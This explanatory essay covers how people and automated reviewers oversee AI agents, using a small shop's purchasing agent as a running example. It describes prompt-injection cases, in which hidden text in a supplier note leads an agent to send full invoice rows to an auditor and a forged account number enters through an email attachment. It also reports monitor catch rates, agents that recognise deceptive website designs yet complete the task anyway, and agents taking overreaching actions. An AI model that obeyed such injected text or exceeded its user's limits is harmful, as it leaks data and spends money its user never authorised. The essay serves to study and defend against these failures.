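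OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that sees more than Anthropic's does. It receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. This access helps the reviewer tell whether the agent found an account number in a file or made it up, but also exposes the reviewer to whatever the file contains. No published test appears to compare the two designs on the same actions. Anthropic's 83% catch rate was measured on real cases and OpenAI's 90.3% on invented ones, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

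A Codex user can overrule a denial for one exact action, but the retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again. Users and companies can also rewrite the reviewer's policy, and the company's version takes precedence. A programmer might be able to rewrite the policy, but the shop owner would have to rely on the default.

### Objections to automated review

Anthropic and OpenAI are evaluating reviewers for agents they sell, and both gain if customers interrupt those agents less often. They have published some unflattering figures, including the 17%, and OpenAI has made its reviewer's code public so that others can test it. Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it, so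 the test shows little about what the reviewer adds. In the most relevant independent study, Yan's simulation of everyday tasks, a model stopped about 54% of overreaching actions. That is well below the companies' figures and slightly below the share that people stopped in the same study.

A reviewer also can't know what the user never said. If the owner types "reorder whatever is running low", nothing in her message or the order shows that forty boxes is too many. Her past orders would help. In Ning and colleagues' study, showing one model the 50 most relevant past events raised its success rate from 35% to 63% on details it could infer. But more history hardly helped with details that only the user knew, and it made agents ask fewer questions. A reviewer with the owner's order history could flag forty boxes as unusual, but only she would know whether a school had placed a big order that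 morning.

Automated review could also make people less attentive to the failures that remain. If only three actions in 10,000 reach the user, she gets very little practice, and research on rare targets suggests that she will expect the next one to be harmless too. But the reviewer has already filtered the requests that reach her. With Anthropic's error rates and two harmful actions in 200, about two-thirds of what the reviewer blocks would be harmful, compared with 1% of all actions. If the harness showed her those blocked actions, she would see only two or three a day and have good reason to be suspicious of them.

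This doesn't help with harmful actions that the reviewer allows, because the owner never sees a request for them. She can catch them only by noticing their effects, and months without trouble give her little reason to look. Nobody seems to have measured whether people check an agent's finished work less carefully once an automated reviewer handles approvals. Until someone does, the owner would be wise to keep her two fixed rules for large orders and new accounts, because she then sees those requests even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

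## Designing review for people who are not experts

The shop owner's two fixed rules ensure that she sees large orders and payments to new accounts, but whether she can tell a good one from a bad one depends on what she is asked to judge.

### What she can and can't judge

A shop owner knows what her shop sells, which suppliers it uses and how much money it can lose without missing the rent. She usually can't tell what a command will do, what a clause in a supplier's new terms commits her to, or where the contents of a file came from. But an agent can often describe an action in terms she can judge.

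| Hard for her to judge | Easier for her to judge |
|---|---|
| Run `rm -rf ./invoices_old`? | Delete 312 invoices from 2019 to 2023? You have no other copy. |
| Accept the revised clause 7.2? | Let this supplier raise prices without notice? It now has to give you 30 days. |
| Send `list_final.csv` to the print shop? | Send the print shop 840 customers' names, home addresses and phone numbers? |

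The descriptions on the right help only if they are correct. Software can reliably count the invoices in a folder, but a contract clause is harder to describe correctly because a language model has to interpret it, and the owner can't check the interpretation. The agent may do better to hold off on accepting the new terms and suggest that she ask a lawyer.

In the simulation described earlier, people without software backgrounds stopped about 60% of an agent's overreaching actions when the requests concerned spending, messages and deletions. This suggests that non-experts can judge familiar consequences fairly well, though the simulation didn't compare different wordings of the same request.

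Expertise helps less than one might expect. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. They found that these developers took four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. The developers relied on the agent's plan, relied on test results (both described earlier), skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature written in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". The shop owner could likewise read every line of a supplier's contract without knowing enough to judge it.

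The developers did have some advantages. Several wrote standing instructions, kept lists of forbidden actions, or split the work into pieces small enough to test. The owner could also split the work, by asking for "reorder envelopes" instead of "reorder whatever is running low, and deal with the supplier invoices". Some developers also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher, reading every line of code that other people depended on but letting the agent run freely on a prototype.

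The interviews show which shortcuts people use, but not how many mistakes got through as a result. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. *Looks Fine to Me* adds a reason not to rely on people's own sense of when they need help. Its participants felt about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

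### Showing what an action will do

Describing one action's effect isn't enough if the harm comes from several actions together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could happen in the shop. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Each step seems fine, but together they would send the auditor the full rows, which the user ruled out.

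Hossain and colleagues designed an approval request for such cases. The software records what the agent does and doesn't use the agent's own account. It also tracks which sources went into each file, so `report.csv` stays linked to the raw invoices even if the agent has renamed or reformatted them. The request quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact file and recipient, and explains in a sentence or two that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind that explanation. The request doesn't call the action a violation, so the user still has to compare it with her restriction.

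The study tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers from social media and did not report whether they had technical experience. Each volunteer saw one of four types of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
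| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People approved fewer harmless actions as the requests became more informative, so they may have become a little stricter. But they also got better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the new design.

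Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The benefit of organising them around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the new design led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. It also didn't help when the violation passed through several intermediate steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each version.

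Software can also use the same records to block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues blocked every action that their monitor judged a violation or couldn't resolve. One agent then carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Without the user's own restriction, the monitor caught only 38% of the violations that built up over several steps, instead of 86%, and raised three times as many false alarms. So typing "totals only" is worth the owner's time, even if she never reads a request about it.

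However, the monitor needs a complete record, and it caught only 64% of these violations when parts were missing. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unresolved cases to the user and stating what evidence is missing. The user could help if the missing evidence concerned something she knows, such as whether she had edited the file herself. If it were missing from the agent's technical log, she would probably have to guess, so blocking the action would be safer. The researchers also warn that people might trust a confidently worded but wrong summary, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice one.

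### Reviewing a plan, a step or a finished batch

A plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that shows its plan as a list the user can edit. Its designers hypothesized that users would contribute knowledge of how the task should go, plan better than the agent in some areas, and need to monitor the agent less afterwards.

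*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with people much like the shop owner. The study analysed the results of 248 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants, who each worked on six everyday tasks such as repaying a credit card, booking flights and setting an alarm. The participants reported moderate experience with language models, and the tasks needed no technical training. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent ran in a simulation on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones.

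Three of the six plans were already correct, and editing made them worse on average. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when participants could not intervene, but 75% when they could edit the plan. Editing did help with a currency exchange task in which the plan had combined two transactions into one step. Nobody got the right result without editing, while 10% to 13% did with editing.

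Participants also trusted most of the flawed plans. When they couldn't edit a flawed plan, 79% to 97% of them trusted it, depending on the task and group. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than commands, as reported earlier, but that shows only that they engage with plans. Of the 121 participants in He and colleagues' study who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but they often changed the wrong ones.

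Reviewing each step clearly helped in one task, where the agent often chose a trip to Japan that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when participants could correct its steps. Across all six tasks, though, the agent succeeded 54% of the time when participants could change neither the plan nor the steps and 56% when they could change both, which isn't a reliable difference. Doing both also took more mental effort. Newer agents write better plans, so users would have fewer errors to fix and more good plans they could make worse, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

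A user who follows the agent step by step can also help it resist manipulation by websites. Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied 16 types of deceptive design, including ones that might lead a shopper to pay for something she doesn't want. Agents often failed to recognise the deception, and sometimes recognised it but completed the task anyway. Human oversight helped avoid these traps, but it increased mental load and led to attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on one part of the screen and overlook others. The owner might check the price of the envelopes and miss a pre-ticked box that turns the order into a monthly subscription.

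Reviewing a finished batch interrupts her only once. At closing time, she could go through ten filled baskets and six draft emails, and would see two identical invoices next to each other. But a batch can be too long to check properly. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display to help people find errors, but according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), it increased users' confidence more than their accuracy. This is a problem because a confident user has less reason to look again.

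Corrections also add to the work of reviewing a batch. Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study felt they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts too. A product could reduce this work by showing only what has changed since the last review.

None of the three is best for every mistake. A wrong goal is easiest to catch in the plan, but the plan wouldn't reveal a mistake such as forty boxes instead of four. Checking an individual step is worth the interruption if the agent can't undo it, and most other work can wait for the batch. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also summarises a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them, so users still need requests they can understand, even when the timing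 is better.

### Making checking cheaper

Explanations may not be enough to help non-experts, since in many experiments people who were given them still accepted wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking the explanation takes about as long as doing the task, they may as well accept the advice.

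In five studies, 731 people from Prolific had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, a task that requires no expertise. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and others got the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up").

In small and medium mazes, the drawn path didn't measurably reduce how often people accepted a wrong exit. It did in the largest mazes, because following a line is much easier than searching a 50-by-50 grid. The written directions were no better than no explanation. In another version, the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

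An agent's three-paragraph explanation of why it chose a supplier is like the written directions. A note such as "Quantity: 40 (you usually order 4)" is more like the path that changes colour, because it takes a second to read and shows the user the problem.

In the maze studies, the AI's explanation always revealed its mistakes, because a wrong path went through a wall. A real agent's explanation can sound reasonable and still be wrong, or it can leave out the problem. Explanations are therefore most useful when the owner can check them against something she already knows or can open, such as last month's order, rather than relying on the agent again.

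### Making people stop and think

Some designs make review harder on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at strategic points, because people don't easily switch from quick, habitual decisions to careful ones in the middle of a task.

The best-known test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants were members of the public recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For each photograph of a meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. To make people think first, Buçinca and colleagues had some participants choose an answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation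 immediately, in some cases with a note about the AI's uncertainty.

| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, thinking first more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those without AI. Across all questions, it made almost no difference. These averages imply that thinking first slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%, because people sometimes rejected good advice. That drop may be due to chance. If it is real, thinking first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

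Agents that handle routine orders are wrong far less often than that. If one action in 100 is a mistake, the same rates imply that friction is worthwhile only when missing a mistake is at least 26 times as harmful as rejecting a good action. A payment to a forged account easily meets that condition, unlike an awkward sentence in an email. This is a rough calculation from a task about food, but it supports adding friction only to the few actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

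To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, thinking first raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people high in this trait and from 9% to 26% among those low in it. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, people high in the trait improved from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% among those low in it could be chance. Friction may therefore be least helpful to the people who most want the agent to do the thinking.

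People don't necessarily like the designs that make them more accurate. Participants found the system more complex when they had to think first, and those who liked and trusted it most tended to do worst when it was wrong. But when they rated how much they wanted to use the system often, they averaged 3.62 out of 5 with thinking first and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both kinds of design scored well above having no AI. A developer who chooses between designs by user ratings might still drop the more accurate one, much as OpenAI put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. But the small difference suggests that people would tolerate some friction, at least for the quarter of an hour the study took. The effect of thinking first could weaken over months as people get used to it, and a user who has to wait 30 seconds may look at her phone instead of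 thinking.

The three kinds of friction didn't differ significantly in how well they worked, so a developer can choose the least annoying one. For the shop, that is probably asking "How many boxes of envelopes do you need?" before showing the agent's figure. The owner types "4" in two seconds, and the software can compare the two numbers for her.

### Undo and defaults

People often recognise damage more easily than they can predict it, so undo is especially valuable to non-experts. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts them. The agent can also inspect what each command changed and return to an earlier state.

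In a test of YoloFS, agents ran 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they remained in the staging area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. The test shows that the changes can be reversed, but not that ordinary users would spot the harmful changes from those three tasks in a list.

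Undo works poorly for much of the shop's business. The owner can't take back a leaked password, and the staging area holds only files. A delay can sometimes serve the same purpose, such as holding emails for ten minutes and payments until the evening. This gives the owner time to change her mind, but some customers will wait longer for an answer. Undo also requires someone to notice the problem. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports of damage where it was clear what the user knew, 10% of users found out only later and 8% never did.

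Defaults matter most for people who never open the settings, and even experienced users may not change them. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they used the agent's default mode and had hardly touched its configuration. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six coding agents and found little agreement. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked before changing files in the project folder, while Codex, Cursor and OpenCode didn't. Only Codex and Cursor turned on a sandbox by default. A user who chooses one of these products for its price or writing style also chooses a level of protection, probably without knowing it.

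Strict defaults can backfire. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked legitimate work and repeatedly prompted users for permission to run commands without protection, until users switched the sandbox off. The shop owner's two fixed rules would make a sensible default, leaving the agent free to read, search and draft. They produce few requests, so she would have little reason to turn them off.

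### One request, rewritten

Suppose the shop's agent has found an invoice with a forged account number and wants to pay it. A poor request might look like this:

> **Allow accounting.create_payment?**
>
> Payee: Harlow Paper. Amount: 486.00. Reference: INV-2291.
>
> Buttons: Continue / Always allow / Decline

Everything in it may be true, and the owner would almost certainly approve it. A better version could be:

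> **Pay $486 to a bank account you have never used?**
>
> The invoice is in the name of Harlow Paper. Your last 14 payments to Harlow Paper went to an account ending in 7710. This one would go to an account ending in 3058.
>
> The new number comes from an email attachment that arrived on Tuesday (open it).
>
> You may not get the money back. The invoice is due in nine days.
>
> Buttons: Not yet / Show the phone number saved for Harlow Paper / Pay the new account

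| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The first line gives the amount and the unfamiliar account, not the name of a software function | She may read only one line, and she can judge this one |
| The old and new account endings appear together | She hasn't memorised either, and comparing them takes a few seconds instead of a search through old invoices |
| The request gives the source of the new number, with a link | She can check it herself, and an unexpected attachment is a reason for suspicion |
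| It mentions the risk of permanent loss and the due date | She can see that a mistake would be expensive and that waiting costs nothing |
| "Not yet" comes first, and "Always allow" is gone | A hurried tap on the first button does no harm, and no single tap can approve future payments |
| It offers the phone number that she saved earlier | Only the supplier can confirm the change, and a number printed on a forged invoice may be forged too |

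The software should take the account numbers and payment history from the shop's own records, not from the agent's description, because hidden text in the invoice could lead the agent to call the new account familiar. The request omits the invoice reference and the agent's reasoning because they would take time to read without helping her decide.

This version will raise false alarms when a supplier really has changed banks, and it can't show an old account for a new supplier. Nobody has tested this wording, though its main parts resemble designs that helped people in the experiments above.

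The better request is also several times longer than the poor version, so she can't read one like it for every action. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 33 seconds with the most informative design. At that pace, three requests a day would take her less than two minutes, but 200 would take almost two hours. The usual $72 envelope order doesn't need a request like this, because her card limit already caps what a mistake could cost.

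## Responsibility for oversight and tests of whether it works

A clearer request gives the shop owner a better chance of stopping the payment to the forged account, but she could still approve it. What she could have known and done determines how much she is to blame and whether her approval was ever much of a safeguard.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of her situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

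| Condition | The shop owner meets it if | She doesn't meet it if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Declining stops the payment | The agent has already sent the money |
| Epistemic access | She can see that the account is new and knows how to check it | The request shows only the supplier's name and the amount |
| Self-control | She can attend to the request, decide, and act on her decision | She is exhausted, or the work is too dull for anyone to stay alert |
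| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent a bad payment, even at the cost of a delay | She mainly wants the request to go away |

Sterz and colleagues call a "Decline" button that doesn't stop the payment a pseudo-option. An unattractive option still counts as real, so a working button gives the owner causal power even if declining would annoy her supplier.

Self-control here depends on the task as well as on willpower. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person can't help losing focus. An owner who has answered 200 routine requests may also lack self-control in this sense, through no fault of her own.

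Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. If the request hid the change of account, the owner lacked the necessary knowledge, so she was neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for failing to stop the payment. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying this definition directly to legal responsibility, which varies between areas of law.

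The definition doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that differs between settings. It is also a conceptual argument, so it can help explain why the owner missed a forged account, but finding out how often she would miss one requires a test.

### When a human overseer makes a flawed system look safe

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence he reviewed suggests that people can't do what the policies require.

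Green's second criticism follows from the first. A policy permits a flawed system on the condition that a person checks its decisions. If the person can't catch the flaws, the condition makes the system look acceptable without preventing the harm. Green argues that it also lets the vendor and the government agency avoid accountability, since they can point to the person who was supposed to be checking.

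Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification democratically before the agency could adopt the system. A shop can't hold a public review, but the demand for evidence applies equally to AI agents. A developer that counts user approval as protection against forged invoices should be able to show that users catch them.

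One reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. It can give an organisation someone who must explain a decision, and give the people affected someone they can appeal to. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, and the customer asks the owner to look again. The owner can correct this mistake even if she rarely catches errors herself, because the customer has already found it. She only needs the power to reverse the decision and the willingness to listen.

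This is a good reason to keep a person available, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to relying on that person to prevent harm, because people complain about a forged payment only after the money has gone. Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but they cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and they argue against dismissing oversight before working out what makes it effective.

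### Blame for what the user couldn't control

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which responsibility lands on a person who had little control over what the system did. The name refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, summarises a moral crumple zone as protecting the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

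An approval log could easily have this effect. After the forged payment, the log would show the time and the owner's tap on "Continue". It might not show that the request left out the change of account, that it was her ninetieth that day, or that the developer had chosen the wording. Someone who read only the log would correctly conclude that she had authorised the payment, but might also infer, perhaps wrongly, that she could have prevented it.

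*Don't blame me* (2026) studied people who oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants with a meaningful choice. The participants' judgments roughly matched the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out.

If the request clearly showed that the account was new and the owner approved it unread, she shares responsibility with whoever else could have prevented the loss. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on AI safety with contributors from 13 countries, divide the work of oversight between developers, who build the means for it, and the organisations that deploy agents, which choose when to use them. The shop owner is both deployer and overseer. According to the report, methods for attributing responsibility when agents fail are still at an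 early stage.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act gives some of this responsibility to companies, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the act, a provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally. According to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the act also applies to providers based outside the EU if they put systems on the EU market.

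Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
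- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring the system to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An organisation therefore can't meet this requirement by assigning oversight to an untrained employee who has no power to refuse.

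These duties cover three of the four conditions fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in the act that corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law regulates conduct, though its penalties give companies a reason to comply. They also object that Article 14 singles out automation bias and leaves out exhaustion, motivation and other biases. Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy if people have as little control over it as they have over the effect of rare targets. The list also requires overseers to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. This gap matters more for the forged invoice, because the forged account number arrived as input, in an email attachment.

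The act doesn't define how effective oversight has to be. Technical standards should fill in some of the detail, but courts will have to decide whether a particular arrangement is good enough. A provider could supply every item on the list and still have overseers who miss most errors.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force and has moved the deadlines for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam grading, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

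Most consumer agents will remain outside these rules after those dates. An agent sold for email, shopping and office work isn't high-risk merely because it can spend money. Someone who uses an agent to book a family holiday isn't a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The shop owner is a deployer, since she uses the agent for her business, but ordering envelopes and paying invoices aren't on the list of high-risk uses. If she bought a system to rank applicants for a Saturday job, Article 26 would require her to assign a competent, trained person, presumably herself, to oversee it.

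Singapore's governance framework for agents fits her situation better. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the framework calls on organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has specified. The forged payment falls under at least two of these. But the rule still depends on the person approving being able to judge the request.

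### How overseeing agents can erode the ability to oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent can itself worsen the overseer's judgment, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The skill loss described earlier is a large part of their argument.

Under the proposed remedy, developers should design agents that support careful judgment, and the organisations that deploy agents should protect the people who oversee them. A lone user can adopt only some of the organisational measures.

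| Measure | What an organisation can do | What the shop owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | End long review sessions before attention fades | Stop reviewing for a while, if the requests can wait |
| Rotation | Move people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI | Alternate between using the agent and working by hand |
| Shifts | Share long or high-stakes oversight among several people | Nothing, unless she hires someone |
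| Separate roles | Choose an approver who doesn't benefit from approval | Nothing, because the business is hers |
| Practice without AI | Require regular unaided work | Place one order a month herself |
| Training | Teach people which errors to expect and how to notice flagging attention | Use whatever the developer provides |
| Incentives | Drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and reward careful review | Little, since every delay costs her own business |

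Practice without AI is probably the most useful of these for her. One order a month would take only a few minutes and keep her familiar with normal prices and quantities. It would help less with spotting a forged invoice, which she may never have been able to do.

Breaks, rotation and separate roles have an advantage over careful instructions because they don't depend on the reviewer noticing that her judgment has slipped. But Mitchell and colleagues drew their list of these measures from existing research and their own ideas, and didn't test whether they improve oversight of agents.

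Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the harm to people's thinking is modest and will fade as they adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often across a long plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. The difference between the two tools is real, but the evidence for lasting harm is thin. It includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who used language models to write essays, neither of which measures how well people oversee agents.

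Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can fully make up for hours of fatigue or for a user who lacks the knowledge to judge the task. The experiments on request design support them, since people approved about a quarter of unsafe actions even with the best version.

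The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that an agent flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. Training on users' preferences wouldn't remove the need for oversight, because people may prefer answers that discourage scrutiny. The reply is persuasive about agents in use now, but it doesn't show that the user is the best person to catch the remaining failures. An automated reviewer is already much better than users at catching dangerous commands.

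### Time, edits and refusals

An organisation that relies on human approval can check whether people really review actions before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author is a former US bank regulator, proposes classifying agents by how people actually supervise them. At one level, a person approves every important action. At the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard. Under this scheme, if the records show that people approve by reflex, the agent belongs at the higher level of autonomy, whatever its settings.

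By this standard, the shop's agent might already be paying invoices on its own. The owner's settings require her approval for each payment, but if she approves every one within two seconds, the requirement makes almost no difference.

Time per decision is the easiest measure to collect. The clearer request about the forged account contains about 70 words, which would take most people more than 15 seconds to read, so an approval after two seconds shows that she didn't read it all. An approval after 40 seconds is weaker evidence of care, because she may have spent 38 of them serving a customer.

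Hsu and colleagues would also track how often reviewers edit or refuse what the agent proposes. These rates are as ambiguous as the approval rate, but changes over time can be more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when the agent's work gets more complex. They also suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. If the owner stops opening attached invoices before large payments, she may have become less attentive or learned which suppliers she can trust.

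### Seeded test errors

A seeded test error is a deliberate, harmless mistake that the tester places among real requests to see whether the reviewer catches it. For example, the software could copy a routine order, change four boxes to forty, and show it to the owner as usual. It would record her decision, block the order either way, and then tell her it was a test. Unlike the other measures, this one gives a detection rate directly, because the tester knows which requests are wrong.

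Suppose she catches 3 of 20 seeded errors, or 15%. With so few errors, her true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share caught (0.15), *n* is the number of seeded errors (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 20.6% plus or minus 15.4 percentage points, or roughly 5% to 36%.

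The test still shows that her approval is clearly a poor safeguard against such errors, because if she caught half of them, she would score three or fewer out of 20 less than once in 700 tests. But the test can't distinguish a reviewer who catches one error in 20 from one who catches one in three. It also couldn't easily show improvement. If she caught 6 of 20 after a training course, her score would have doubled, but the new interval, about 15% to 52%, would overlap heavily with the old one.

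Seeding more errors would narrow the range. Catching 30 of 200 gives an interval of about 11% to 21%. In the hypothetical month described earlier, the owner reviewed 200 actions, ten of them mistaken. At two seeded errors a month, she would need ten months to see 20 and more than eight years to see 200. Putting all 20 into one month would be quicker, but it would raise the share of mistaken actions from 5% to about 14%. People detect errors better when errors are common, so the test would probably overstate her usual detection rate.

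A company can combine results from many users, as Anthropic did when it showed one dangerous command to each of 1,053 testers. That gives a fairly precise average but doesn't measure how well any one person reviews.

The choice of errors matters as much as their number. Suppose ten of the 20 errors were wrong quantities and ten were new account numbers, and she caught three of the quantities and none of the account numbers. Her overall detection rate of 15% would not show that she did worse on the more serious errors. With only ten account errors in the test, though, her true rate for them could still be as high as 28%. As with any detection rate, the tester also has to count her false alarms.

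Hsu and colleagues leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. Testers can easily plant a quantity ten times too large, but a real attacker would try to make a forged invoice look ordinary. High scores on obvious errors would therefore be weak evidence that people can catch fraud, though low scores are more informative because someone who misses obvious errors is unlikely to catch subtle ones.

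### Surveillance, gaming and trust

All these measures require recording how a person works. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge staff. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the tests to punish people. The shop owner has no employer, but the developer of her agent could learn when she is tired, how quickly she spends money and which mistakes she misses. Storing the results only on her own computer would remove much of that risk.

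People also change their behaviour to suit a measure, often in ways that defeat its purpose. A reviewer whose manager checks her decision times can leave each request open for 30 seconds while she does something else. If her manager wants more refusals, she can refuse harmless actions. If her score depends on catching seeded errors, she may learn what they look like. Sterz and colleagues describe a related problem with accountability, in which people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad decision stand. Developers also have an incentive to seed easy errors, since a high detection rate makes their product look safer.

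An organisation can reduce the pressure to game a test by changing the work when people fail. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who miss errors could get a break, a change of task or retraining. Hsu and colleagues go further and propose reclassifying the agent, which would require the organisation to treat it as more autonomous and control it accordingly. If the shop owner does poorly, the software could suggest a lower card limit or fewer requests.

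Seeded errors may also reduce an owner's trust in her agent. If she discovers that it proposed a false payment on purpose, she may wonder what else it invents, so the developer should get her agreement beforehand and identify each test as soon as she has answered. Even with her agreement, she may begin to treat every strange request as a test. She would still decline a forged payment, but she might not phone the supplier or warn anyone about the fraud. The software must also block every seeded action, even if she approves it. If a bug let one through, the log would show that she had approved a mistake the developer wrote.
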